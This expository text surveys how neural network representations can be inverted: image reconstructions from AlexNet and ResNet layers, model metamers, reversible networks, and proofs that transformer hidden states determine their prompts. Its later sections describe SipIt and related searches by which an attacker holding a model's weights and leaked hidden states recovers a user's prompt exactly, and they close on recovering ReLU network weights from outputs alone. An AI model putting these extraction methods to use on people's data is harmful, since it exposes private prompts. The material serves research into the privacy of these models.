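Unlike the line-break study, inverting a layer doesn't require finding the right variable to trace. A researcher records a photograph's representation at some layer and tries to reconstruct the image from it. Everything in the reconstruction comes either from the layer or from assumptions about what photographs look like, and the difficulty is telling which.

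Two methods from the mid-2010s reconstruct an image from its representation in a layer. One searches for an image that produces the same representation, and the other trains a second network to estimate the original photograph from it. Both were tested on AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which produces the class scores.

### Searching for a matching image

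Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent. Let Φ(x) be the representation of an image x, and Φ₀ that of the original photograph. Apart from a fixed rescaling of the pixels, they minimise

|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|² + a·A(x) + b·V(x).

Only the first term depends on the layer. A(x) is the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, and penalising it keeps those values within a normal range. V(x) is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels, V is 3 for the values 0, 1, 0, 1, but 1 for 0, 0, 1, 1 and ⅓ for the smooth ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1. Penalising V therefore suppresses speckle but also blurs real edges. Together, A and V form an *image prior*, a set of assumptions about images in general that contains no information about this particular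 photograph.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a decoder for each layer. It takes a representation φ as input and returns an image, and training on ImageNet photographs minimises the squared difference between that image and the original. For a squared error, the best possible answer is an average,

f(φ) = E[x | Φ(x) = φ],

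taken over all photographs with that representation and weighted by how common they are. This decoder has no explicit penalty for unnatural images. It learns its prior from the training photographs.

The two methods can give different answers even in one dimension. Suppose a layer computes |x| and outputs 3, so the input was either 3 or −3. A search without a penalty ends at one of them, depending on where it starts. If the two inputs are equally common, the best decoder returns their average, 0, for which the layer would output 0 instead of 3. Adding a penalty of 0.1·x² to the search moves its answer to 2.73 or −2.73, so the penalty also makes the answer less accurate.

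A search finds an image whose representation at the layer is nearly the same as the original's. A decoder instead estimates the original image and blurs the details that the representation leaves uncertain.

### What each layer of AlexNet gave back

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their representations at every step of AlexNet. They measured the error as the distance between the representations of a photograph and its reconstruction, divided by the average distance between the representations of different photographs.

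| Layer | Error of the search | Image from the search | Image from the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| first convolutional | 20.3% | nearly a copy | very similar to the original |
| last convolutional | 19.0% | faithful but fuzzy | similar, without fine detail |
| first fully connected | 18.7% | similar parts, rearranged | much blurrier |
| second fully connected | 15.5% | several copies of the object or its parts | blurry, with colours and rough positions |
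| class scores | 8.5% | some recognisable parts | blurry, with colours and rough positions |

The error is lowest at the class scores, although the image reconstructed from them is among the least faithful. The error measures only how closely the reconstruction's representation matches the original's, and a thousand scores are easier to match than tens of thousands of activations. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the later layers showed several flamingos or flamingo parts of different sizes in different places. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deep layers keep only a sketch of the objects, which is enough to classify them.

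Dosovitskiy and Brox instead measured pixel error, which roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Their reconstructions from the deep layers kept colour and position, while those from the search were sharper but lost both. A search ends with an imperfect match to the representation, and colour may depend on differences smaller than the remaining mismatch. A decoder trained on many pairs of representations and photographs can learn to use these differences, but it could also have learned which colours are likely.

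Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet together with the decoders, only to reconstruct images, to find out how much classification training contributes to the loss of information. The decoder could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and errors from the deeper layers fell considerably. The layers are therefore large enough to hold much more of the image than they do after training for classification.

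They also replaced all the positive activations in a layer with one fixed value. In the first fully connected layer, this hardly changed the reconstructions. The decoder for that layer therefore relied almost entirely on which units were active, meaning which side of each unit's threshold the image fell on.

### A better match and a worse image

In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) repeated the gradient search on ResNet-50 with a photograph of a dalmatian. Reconstructions from the trained network's early layers were nearly perfect copies, while those from later layers showed a cartoon-like dog with a different pattern of spots. In an untrained ResNet-50, the spots disappeared at the depth where the trained network had produced new ones. The new spots therefore seem to come from what the network learned in training rather than from the photograph.

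Badger also tracked the search step by step in the untrained network and found that the images moved further apart as their representations came closer together. Very different images must therefore have nearly the same representation. A lack of units can't be the only reason, because one of the layers from which the image wasn't recovered has over 369,000 outputs, more than the 268,203 numbers in the image.

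Badger considers two explanations for a failed search. A step such as pooling can give different inputs exactly the same output, and no later layer can separate them again, however wide it is. Or a layer can be *ill-conditioned*, meaning that it shrinks some directions so much that they hardly affect the representation. If it shrinks a direction a thousandfold, an error of 0.01 in the output corresponds to an error of 10 in the input. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

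### Moving through the set of equivalent inputs

One can also describe the whole set of inputs that share a representation, rather than recover just one image. This uses the *Jacobian* J, the matrix of a layer's local rates of change. A small step v in the input changes the output by about Jv. If Jv is zero, v is a *null direction*, and a very small step along it leaves the output unchanged to first order.

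For the map f(x, y) = x + y, both rates of change are 1, so J is the row (1, 1), and a step (p, q) changes the output by p + q. The step (1, −1) is therefore null. Moving in this direction from (1, 3) leads through (2, 2) to (4, 0), and all three points have output 4. The set of inputs equivalent to (1, 3) is the line x + y = 4.

Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, describe such sets with the *pullback metric*. It assigns to each input step the length of the output step it causes. With ordinary distances in the output space, the squared length of v is

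|Jv|² = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

For x + y, all four entries of the matrix JᵀJ are 1, and the step (p, q) has length |p + q|. The step (1, 1) has length 2, and the step (1, −1) has length 0. The points (1, 3) and (4, 0) are at distance zero because a path of length zero connects them. If we treat points at distance zero as the same point, each line of constant x + y becomes a single point, and the plane reduces to the possible values of the sum.

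When a map is curved, its null directions change from point to point. For x² + y², the Jacobian is (2x, 2y), and the null direction at (x, y) is (−y, x). Following this direction in tiny steps traces a circle, but a straight step of 0.1 from (1, 0) raises the output from 1 to 1.01. An algorithm must therefore take small steps and keep recomputing the Jacobian. The theory excludes points like the origin, where the Jacobian is zero and so every direction is null, even though no other input gives the output 0.

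Benfenati and Marta extend this theory, and two algorithms from their earlier work, to convolutional and residual networks and to ReLUs. One algorithm builds a set of equivalent inputs, and the other moves from one set to the next. But paths of length zero reach only one connected piece of a set. For |x|, the inputs 3 and −3 have the same output, but every path between them passes through inputs with other outputs.

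An image classifier with 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and 1,000 class scores has at least 149,528 independent null directions wherever its Jacobian exists. This count doesn't show whether moving along these directions changes anything that matters to a person looking at the image. Recovering prompts is a different problem because text can't be changed in such small steps.

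### Model metamers

In the study of colour vision, *metamers* are physically different lights that look the same. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to artificial networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. A *model metamer* is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations at some layer as a natural one. To make one, they started with noise and changed it by gradient descent until the activations matched, as in gradient inversion.

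Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people can recognise such images, called metamers. They used no image prior, because a prior could make an image recognisable when the matched activations alone would not. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of random image pairs match each other, and if the network assigned both images to the same category. In a network with no connections that skip the matched layer, a match there also produces a match at every later layer.

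About twenty people in each experiment sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from the early layers of most networks resembled the original and were easy to recognise. Recognition declined with depth and was near chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The same pattern appeared in five standard ImageNet classifiers and in five networks trained on larger datasets. The participants' mistakes at the late layers showed no reliable pattern either.

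Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on images altered to make texture a less useful clue. People also failed to recognise the words in late-layer metamers from two speech-recognition networks. The mismatch with human perception is therefore not specific to vision or to training with labels.

The metamers also show that each network ignores different things. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks, people recognised the metamers that other networks recognised. If the networks had ignored only differences irrelevant to the task, other networks should have recognised their metamers much more often.

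*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to cause errors, made metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have the same effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted adversarial changes did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a rank correlation of 0.31). Resisting small changes is evidently a separate property from ignoring the same things people ignore.

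The search for a metamer starts from noise and stops when the layer's activations match those for the original photograph, so it tends to find noise-like members of a set that also contains the photograph. A noise-like metamer therefore does not mean that the layer responds to the photograph as it would to arbitrary noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may sample this set unevenly, which could affect comparisons between networks. They also point out that passing their test proves little, because a network that copied its input would pass. The networks they tested predate recent vision models such as DINOv3, whose metamers could differ.

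People might have individual blind spots of the same kind. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. Nobody can compute human metamers by gradient descent, because that requires access to the brain's internal responses. *MAME* proposes using people's perceptual feedback to explore them instead.

### A classifier that discards nothing until its last step

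These results might suggest that a network has to discard information to classify well. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a network that doesn't. They split the representation into two halves, u and v, and each block computes

new u = v, new v = u + F(v),

where F is a small stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To reverse the block, one reads v from the new u, computes F(v) again, and subtracts it from the new v to get u. F itself never has to be inverted, so it may discard information freely.

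For example, let u = 3, v = 5 and F(v) = ReLU(v − 4). Then F(5) = 1, and the block returns v = 5 and u + F(v) = 4. To invert the block, we compute F(5) = 1 from the first output and subtract it from the second, which gives u = 4 − 1 = 3. Where other networks shrink the image by pooling, the i-RevNet rearranges neighbouring pixels into extra channels, which loses no information.

They trained two versions on ImageNet. The error is the share of test images for which the network's first guess was wrong:

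| Network | Reversible up to the final steps | Error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wide | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, compact | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wide version matched ResNet-50's accuracy but needed about seven times as many parameters. The compact version, similar in size to ResNet-50, was two percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon ran the compact version backwards from its last convolutional representation and recovered ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three parts in a million. The inverse uses no image prior and recovered random noise about as accurately.

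This refutes the claim that a network must discard information layer by layer to classify complex images well. It doesn't show that ordinary networks keep everything, because their architectures don't guarantee reversibility as the i-RevNet's does. The i-RevNet also discards information at the end, when it averages over positions, applies a ReLU and projects the result onto 1,000 class scores.

Before that point, the network makes its categories easier to separate without losing information. Simple classifiers trained on successive layers became steadily more accurate, as they did in a ResNet. The layers are continuous and reversible, so they improve this separation without closing any holes in the data.

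The network shrinks many input directions. At a typical photograph, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions accounted for 80% of the Jacobian's total squared stretching, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. The network compresses the remaining directions without eliminating them, but so strongly that a gradient search would struggle to recover them. A failed search in an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, because it may still be present but hard to recover.

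### Excessive invariance

A network can keep information about an object without using it for classification. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this with a modified i-RevNet that is reversible all the way to the output, which has as many numbers as the input. The classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as that of the older VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

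They then combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores this way. An ordinary ResNet-152 has no exact inverse, so they used a gradient search instead, which produced images with the same mismatch between content and scores.

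Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues use the term *invariance-based adversarial examples* for images like these, whose content changes without changing the network's answer. Most work on adversarial examples concerns the opposite failure, in which a tiny change that people don't notice changes the answer.

They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every clue to it. Suppose that in the training set all apples are red and round and all bananas are yellow and long. A classifier can label them all correctly using only colour, so it need not learn shape. It will then call a red banana an apple. In a similar failure on synthetic data, the network learned to distinguish two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, with 100% accuracy. Yet it was possible to move points from the inner sphere to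 the outer one without changing the network's answer.

To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the label into the class scores. They prove that the scores retain all the available information about the label even after the images change. The proof assumes that the training succeeds completely and that the changes to the images don't make the ignored numbers informative again.

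Training networks to resist small changes can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist all changes up to a fixed size were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers. A small change can alter the true category, and a network trained to ignore that change will then be wrong. This finding seems to conflict with the more recognisable metamers from adversarially trained networks, but the tests differ. A metamer starts from noise and has to match a whole layer, while these attacks look for small, meaningful changes and have to keep only the final answer the same.

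### How much comes from the image prior

If a layer always gives the same output for the same image, the representation and the prior make contributions to the reconstruction that are distinct in principle. The representation rules out every image that would have produced a different output, and the prior determines how likely each remaining image is. In an early layer, the remaining images are nearly identical, so the prior adds little information. At AlexNet's first convolution, the strongest smoothness penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi tried raised the error from 10% to 41%.

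At the class scores, the prior largely determines whether the result looks like a photograph. Weakening the penalty there reduced the matching error from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely looked natural any more. But a simple prior can't supply the missing content. When Feather and colleagues added a similar smoothness penalty to their search on AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer of them than of the natural images.

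A decoder's learned prior can supply content that is missing from the representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on three older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale versions of photographs. These descriptions contain no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. The three decoders usually agreed on the colours, including some wrong ones, so agreement between reconstructions doesn't show that a detail came from the representation. Decoders for AlexNet's deep layers also produced somewhat realistic images from randomly generated activations. A decoder with a stronger prior would return sharper images from the same representation, but we would learn nothing about the layer from the added detail.

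A more reliable test is to change one property of the input and see whether the reconstruction changes with it. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple to make a green version and a blue one. The decoder for the class scores reproduced each colour. Apples are rarely blue, so the blue must have come from the scores. Setting the five highest scores to zero made little difference to the image, so most of the information was in the scores of unlikely categories.

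## Recovering prompts from the hidden states of a language model

Reconstructions from the deep layers of an image classifier leave much of the photograph uncertain. Text is different because only finitely many prompts exist up to any given length. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a transformer almost surely gives each of these prompts a different last-token representation. It also presents SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from a model's *hidden states*, the representations at each position of the text.

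### Why two prompts almost surely differ

The proof fixes the prompts and varies the weights. In a toy model with a single weight w, each token is a number, and the last-token representation of a two-token prompt is the second number plus w times the first. The prompts (1, 2) and (3, 1) have the representations 2 + w and 1 + 3w. These differ by 1 − 2w, which is zero only if w is ½. If w comes from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability that it equals ½ is zero.

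For a transformer with billions of weights, the argument has four steps:

1. *The model is real-analytic in its weights.* A function is real-analytic if a power series reproduces it near every point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so do their sums, products and quotients, as long as no denominator is zero. Attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions consist of such parts. For any two prompts s and t, the squared distance between their last-token representations, h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)|², is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights θ.
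2. *A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.* Unless h is zero for all possible weights, the weights that make it zero form a set of *measure zero*. Such a set has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
3. *At least one choice of weights separates the prompts.* This rules out the case in which h is zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, set all the weights inside the layers to zero, so that each layer passes its input on unchanged. The last-token representation is then the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and one can choose these to differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, let one attention head attend from the last position to the first position where they differ and copy a trace of the token there.
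4. *Training doesn't undo this.* One step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Training could produce collisions with positive probability only by squeezing a set of starting weights that has volume into a set that has none. The determinant of I − η∇²L(θ), where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives, gives the factor by which a step changes small volumes. This determinant is also real-analytic, and it isn't zero when all the weights are zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero.

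With a single weight w and loss w²/2, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies w by 1 − η. A step size of 0.5 halves every interval of starting weights, which is harmless, but the last part of the argument has to exclude a step size of 1, which would send every starting weight to 0.

A finite set of prompts has finitely many pairs, and each pair collides with probability zero, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. The result therefore covers all the prompts at once, and "almost surely" refers to the random draw of the starting weights.

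### Assumptions and exceptions

The activation function has to be real-analytic, which excludes the ReLU. Suppose the toy model used ReLU(w) instead of w. The prompts (1, 2) and (3, 2) would then have the representations 2 + ReLU(w) and 2 + 3·ReLU(w), which are equal for every negative w, so a random weight would produce a collision half the time. The proof doesn't cover large ReLU transformers, though they don't necessarily have collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 widely used models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found smooth activation functions in all of them.

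The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Mistral instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys in attention, and the theorem can fail for such models. For example, a one-token prompt and a prompt containing that token twice have identical last-token representations, whatever the weights are. In the first layer, attention at the second position averages two identical vectors, so it returns the same vector as for the single token, and the same happens in every later layer. Putting a special start token before every prompt, as Llama's standard set-up does, removes this exception, because repeating a token then changes how much attention the start token receives.

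Other exceptions have to be constructed deliberately. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other in a prompt leaves the hidden states unchanged. This has zero probability of happening when the starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

The theorem covers gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, for any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to Adam, a more common training method, and to the last-token representations of intermediate layers. The extension still excludes clipping, which caps the size of weights or updates, and training in low-precision arithmetic, both of which are common in the development of large models.

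The theorem concerns exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. Llama-3.1-8B represents each position with 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can form 2^65,536 different vectors. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are vectors, and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Some prompts must therefore share a last-token representation in practice, although such a pair is unlikely to turn up by chance.

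### Five billion comparisons without a collision

The theorem doesn't specify how far apart the representations are, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token representations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons for each model. They found no collisions in any layer of any model, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and Phi. The smallest distances were far above their collision threshold of one millionth.

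In their table of distances by layer, the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B is 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle one and 0.620 in the last. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that later layers separate prompts better, because the representation vectors also get longer. Von Strauss found that the separation in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models stayed roughly constant across layers after correcting for vector length.

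The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were nearly identical pieces of code, typically differing only in line breaks at the end. A random sample contains few such pairs, so they ran a second test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts whose representations were closest to others, added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, and compared the resulting representations. Again they found no collisions.

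They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens if each comparison is between two continuations of the same prompt. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the same calculation gives about 13 billion. If this reading is right, the test covered pairs that differ only in their last token, which are the easiest for a last-token representation to distinguish. Long texts that differ only in one word near the beginning are harder to distinguish.

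To examine how separation depends on the number of differences, Von Strauss divided the distance between two prompts' representations by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The lowest ratios fell as prompts got longer, so those pairs came closer to colliding. He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and, after correcting for length, found no steady change in these measures during training.

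### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Many people run language models with *quantised* numbers, rounded to a few bits, to save memory and computation. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. The table below gives the smallest distances in the final layer. It has two columns for full precision because their table by layer and their table on quantisation give different values for the same models. Different samples of prompts could explain the difference.

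| Model | Full precision (table by layer) | Full precision (quantisation table) | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.274 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.020 | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

They write that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance. Their quantisation table shows this for all three models at 8 bits, but only for Phi-4-mini at 4 bits.

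Von Strauss rounded the activations instead. He found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The two studies are compatible because rounding a weight and rounding an activation have different effects. Rounding the weight 0.73 to 0.75 changes the function 0.73x into 0.75x, which still gives different outputs for different inputs. Rounding activations to the nearest 0.5 turns both 1.10 and 1.20 into 1.0. Von Strauss therefore attributes the collisions to the rounding, not the transformer.

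### SipIt tests one token at a time

SipIt relies on the left-to-right structure of these models. The hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. Someone who knows the earlier tokens can therefore run the model with every possible next token and see which one produces the observed state.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, with values 1, 2 and 4. The hidden state at each position is the token's value plus half the sum of the values before it. A user types "bc", and an attacker who knows the model obtains the two hidden states, 2 and 5.

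| Position | Tokens known so far | State if a | State if b | State if c | Observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | b | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Only b fits at the first position and only c at the second. The search needs at most three tests per position, so the maximum number of tests grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, the search needs at most about a million tests, compared with about 10^94 possible prompts.

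The attacker needs the hidden states at every position of a layer and the model's weights, at least up to that layer. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that these states could leak from a model's cache or from a service that splits the computation between several machines. Their theorem implies that the state at the last position alone determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

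SipIt also needs a weaker property than the one the theorem establishes. It only requires that different tokens produce different states after the same known beginning. In the toy model, "bb" and "ca" both end in the state 3, so the last state can't distinguish them, but SipIt can because their first states are 2 and 4. A successful recovery therefore doesn't test whether different prompts always have different last-token representations.

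SipIt uses gradients to choose the order of its tests, which saves time. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector and computes how to change that vector to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one. It then tests the untried token whose embedding is closest to the vector. A poor choice slows the search but can't cause an error, because SipIt accepts a token only after a forward run reproduces the observed state.

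The method also tolerates small errors in the hidden states. At the second position of the toy example, the candidate states are 2, 3 and 5. The two closest are 1 apart, so with any error below 0.5, the observed state is still closest to the correct candidate. The same is true in a real model whenever the error is less than half the smallest gap between candidate states.

### How well recovery works in practice

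Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and ten random sequences. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. Testing candidates in random order also recovered everything but took about 3,890 seconds. A third method, HardPrompts, recovered nothing. Its developers designed it to find useful prompts for models that combine images and text, so its failure is weak evidence of how difficult the task is.

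SipIt also recovered 150 longer prompts of 100 tokens without error. Sentences from GPT-2's training data took 146 seconds on average, Wikipedia sentences 129, and random token sequences 107. The method therefore doesn't depend on the text being predictable, unlike an image decoder that fills in missing details based on what photographs usually look like. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts. It tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, but took 112 seconds on average for Mistral and 549 for Llama.

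Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 other ten-token prompts and again recovered all of them from GPT-2 Small. They compared the code's method with their own search, which adjusts a continuous vector for up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps before testing any real tokens. It then tests the tokens with the nearest embeddings and commits to one.

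| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| continuous search, 1,000 steps, up to 2,000 candidates | 73% | 17.8 |
| continuous search, 2,000 steps, up to 10,000 candidates | 96% | 30.6 |
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 |

In larger batches, one version of the continuous search recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts, and the other recovered 97.5% of 200. The hidden states contained enough information to recover every prompt, so the failures came from the search. Most failures involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a small error in the vector leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and numbers were easier to recover, and these are often the most sensitive parts of a text.

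With the continuous search, an attacker can also check each chosen token by running the model with it and comparing the result with the observed state. The mismatch stays near zero while the recovery is correct and jumps at the first wrong token. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten billion times as large for failed recoveries as for successful ones, so the attacker can tell whether the recovered text is right without seeing the original.

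Both studies conclude that hidden states are as sensitive as the text. Their experiments support this for an attacker who has the weights and the states at every position, but they don't show that anyone can recover a long prompt exactly from its last-token representation alone.

### Trained inverters and single representations

An earlier approach trains a second model to reconstruct the text. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which starts from the embedding of a whole text, a single vector that search engines and similar systems use to compare documents. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, a trained model generates a candidate text, then repeatedly compares its embedding with the target and corrects the text. In another 2023 study, Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities that a language model assigned to the next token.

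These inverters need far less access than SipIt and can work from the outputs of a model whose weights and hidden states are secret. But training them takes a lot of compute, and their reconstructions are usually approximate. The inverters also learn which texts are likely, so a plausible word in a reconstruction may come from the inverter's training instead of the target vector.

Badger froze a language model and trained a decoder to reproduce the whole input from only the final layer's representation of the last token. The table gives the share of tokens the decoder identified correctly in web text.

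| Length of the text in tokens | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 | 5.3% | 5.6% |

He ran controls on smaller transformers with texts of 512 tokens. The decoder identified 4.7% of tokens from an untrained model and 5.0% from one trained to predict the next token, so next-token training added almost nothing. It identified 33.5% from a transformer trained to reproduce its input. The decoder can therefore recover much more from a single vector if the model has learned to store the text in a readable form.

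A model can predict the next token without storing every word in the last token's representation, because later positions can attend to the hidden states of earlier ones. Badger suggests that Morris and colleagues had better recoveries because their prompts were shorter and less varied. His own results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell steeply with length. With BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, accuracy at 256 tokens was nearly twice as high on mathematical texts as on general ones.

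A larger decoder or more training might recover more of the prompt, and earlier layers might be easier to decode than the last. Badger accepts injectivity for any finite dataset, and the low accuracy is compatible with this because the hidden states can contain the information in a form that a trained decoder can't use.

### What injectivity offers to interpretability

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives probing and causal experiments a sound foundation, because the last-token representation contains the full input. They write that if a probe fails to find a property of the text, the reason can't be that the information is missing. This is correct under the theorem's assumptions. In ordinary image classifiers, a probe can fail because information is missing, since ReLU and pooling layers can merge different inputs.

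Injectivity, however, makes a successful probe harder to interpret. If the representation determines the prompt, it also determines every property of the prompt, including ones irrelevant to the model's task, such as whether the letter "e" appears an odd number of times. A sufficiently powerful probe could in principle compute any of these properties from any layer, so its success would show only that the model had received the text.

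Information about an input can be hard to read from a representation even when every input has a different one. A cryptographic hash function, which computes a short code from a file, is an extreme example. In practice, no two files have the same code, but nobody could train a linear probe to read a file's topic from it. Interpretability researchers therefore care how simple a probe can be and still succeed. Cheng and colleagues found that small probes reached their best accuracy on grammar and meaning around the peak in dimension, which taught them something about how the model arranges this information. A test of injectivity would not have shown this, because its result would be the same before, at and after the peak.

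Information in a representation may also have no effect on the output. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the final representations still differed with the passage and were always at least 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B. The passage may still have affected the probabilities of other words or the text that would follow. Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, such as replacing the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

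The theorem bears on what a low estimated dimension means. Nikolaou and colleagues added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts and tracked the resulting representations through the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The estimated dimension fell from about 21 in the first layer to 16 in the last, while the average smallest distance between representations rose from 1.9 to 4.6. As in image classifiers, a falling estimate is poor evidence that information is gone. Nikolaou and colleagues take the result as evidence against theories in which networks learn by discarding information layer by layer. But the distances could have grown because the representations got longer, and a model can make information so hard to read that it is lost for practical purposes.

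Injectivity is least informative about how a model computes its answers. The proof needs only one setting of the weights that gives two prompts different representations, and its conclusion that a model is almost surely injective applies as much to a model with random weights as to a trained one that can count characters. Knowing that no two prompts share a representation would not have helped Gurnee and colleagues choose which of Haiku's attention heads to examine.

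## Recovering a network's width and weights from its outputs

Recovering an image or a prompt from a representation requires access to the network that produced it. Weight recovery uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that the weights can often be recovered this way when the layers use ReLUs, because the output then consists of flat pieces whose edges reveal the weights.

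### Flat and bent boundaries

A unit in a ReLU network is on when its output is above zero and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Its input space therefore divides into *linear regions*, and the slope of the output changes only at the boundaries between them, where some unit switches.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two units in its first layer, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y). These units switch on the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which are straight and cross without affecting each other. Suppose that one unit in the second layer computes ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(y) − 2). It switches where the sum inside the outer ReLU is zero, and this sum depends on which first-layer units are on:

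| Inputs | Boundary of the second-layer unit |
|---|---|
| x and y positive | x + 2y = 2 |
| x negative, y positive | y = 1 |
| x positive, y negative | x = 2 |
| x and y negative | none |

The boundary comes in from the left at height 1 and turns where it meets the line x = 0. It then slopes down to meet the line y = 0 at (2, 0), where it turns again and continues straight down.

Rolnick and Körding prove that this happens in networks with any depth and number of inputs, except for a set of networks of measure zero. A unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If one of two boundaries bends where they cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper unit. If neither bends, the two units are in the same layer. One can therefore work out the network's architecture from where the boundaries bend.

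We can work out a weight from the size of a bend. At x = 0, the boundary in the example changes from 2y = 2 to x + 2y = 2. The new term comes from ReLU(x), so the weight of ReLU(x) is half that of ReLU(y). If the weight of ReLU(x) were 4 instead of 1, the boundary would turn more steeply and reach y = 0 at x = ½.

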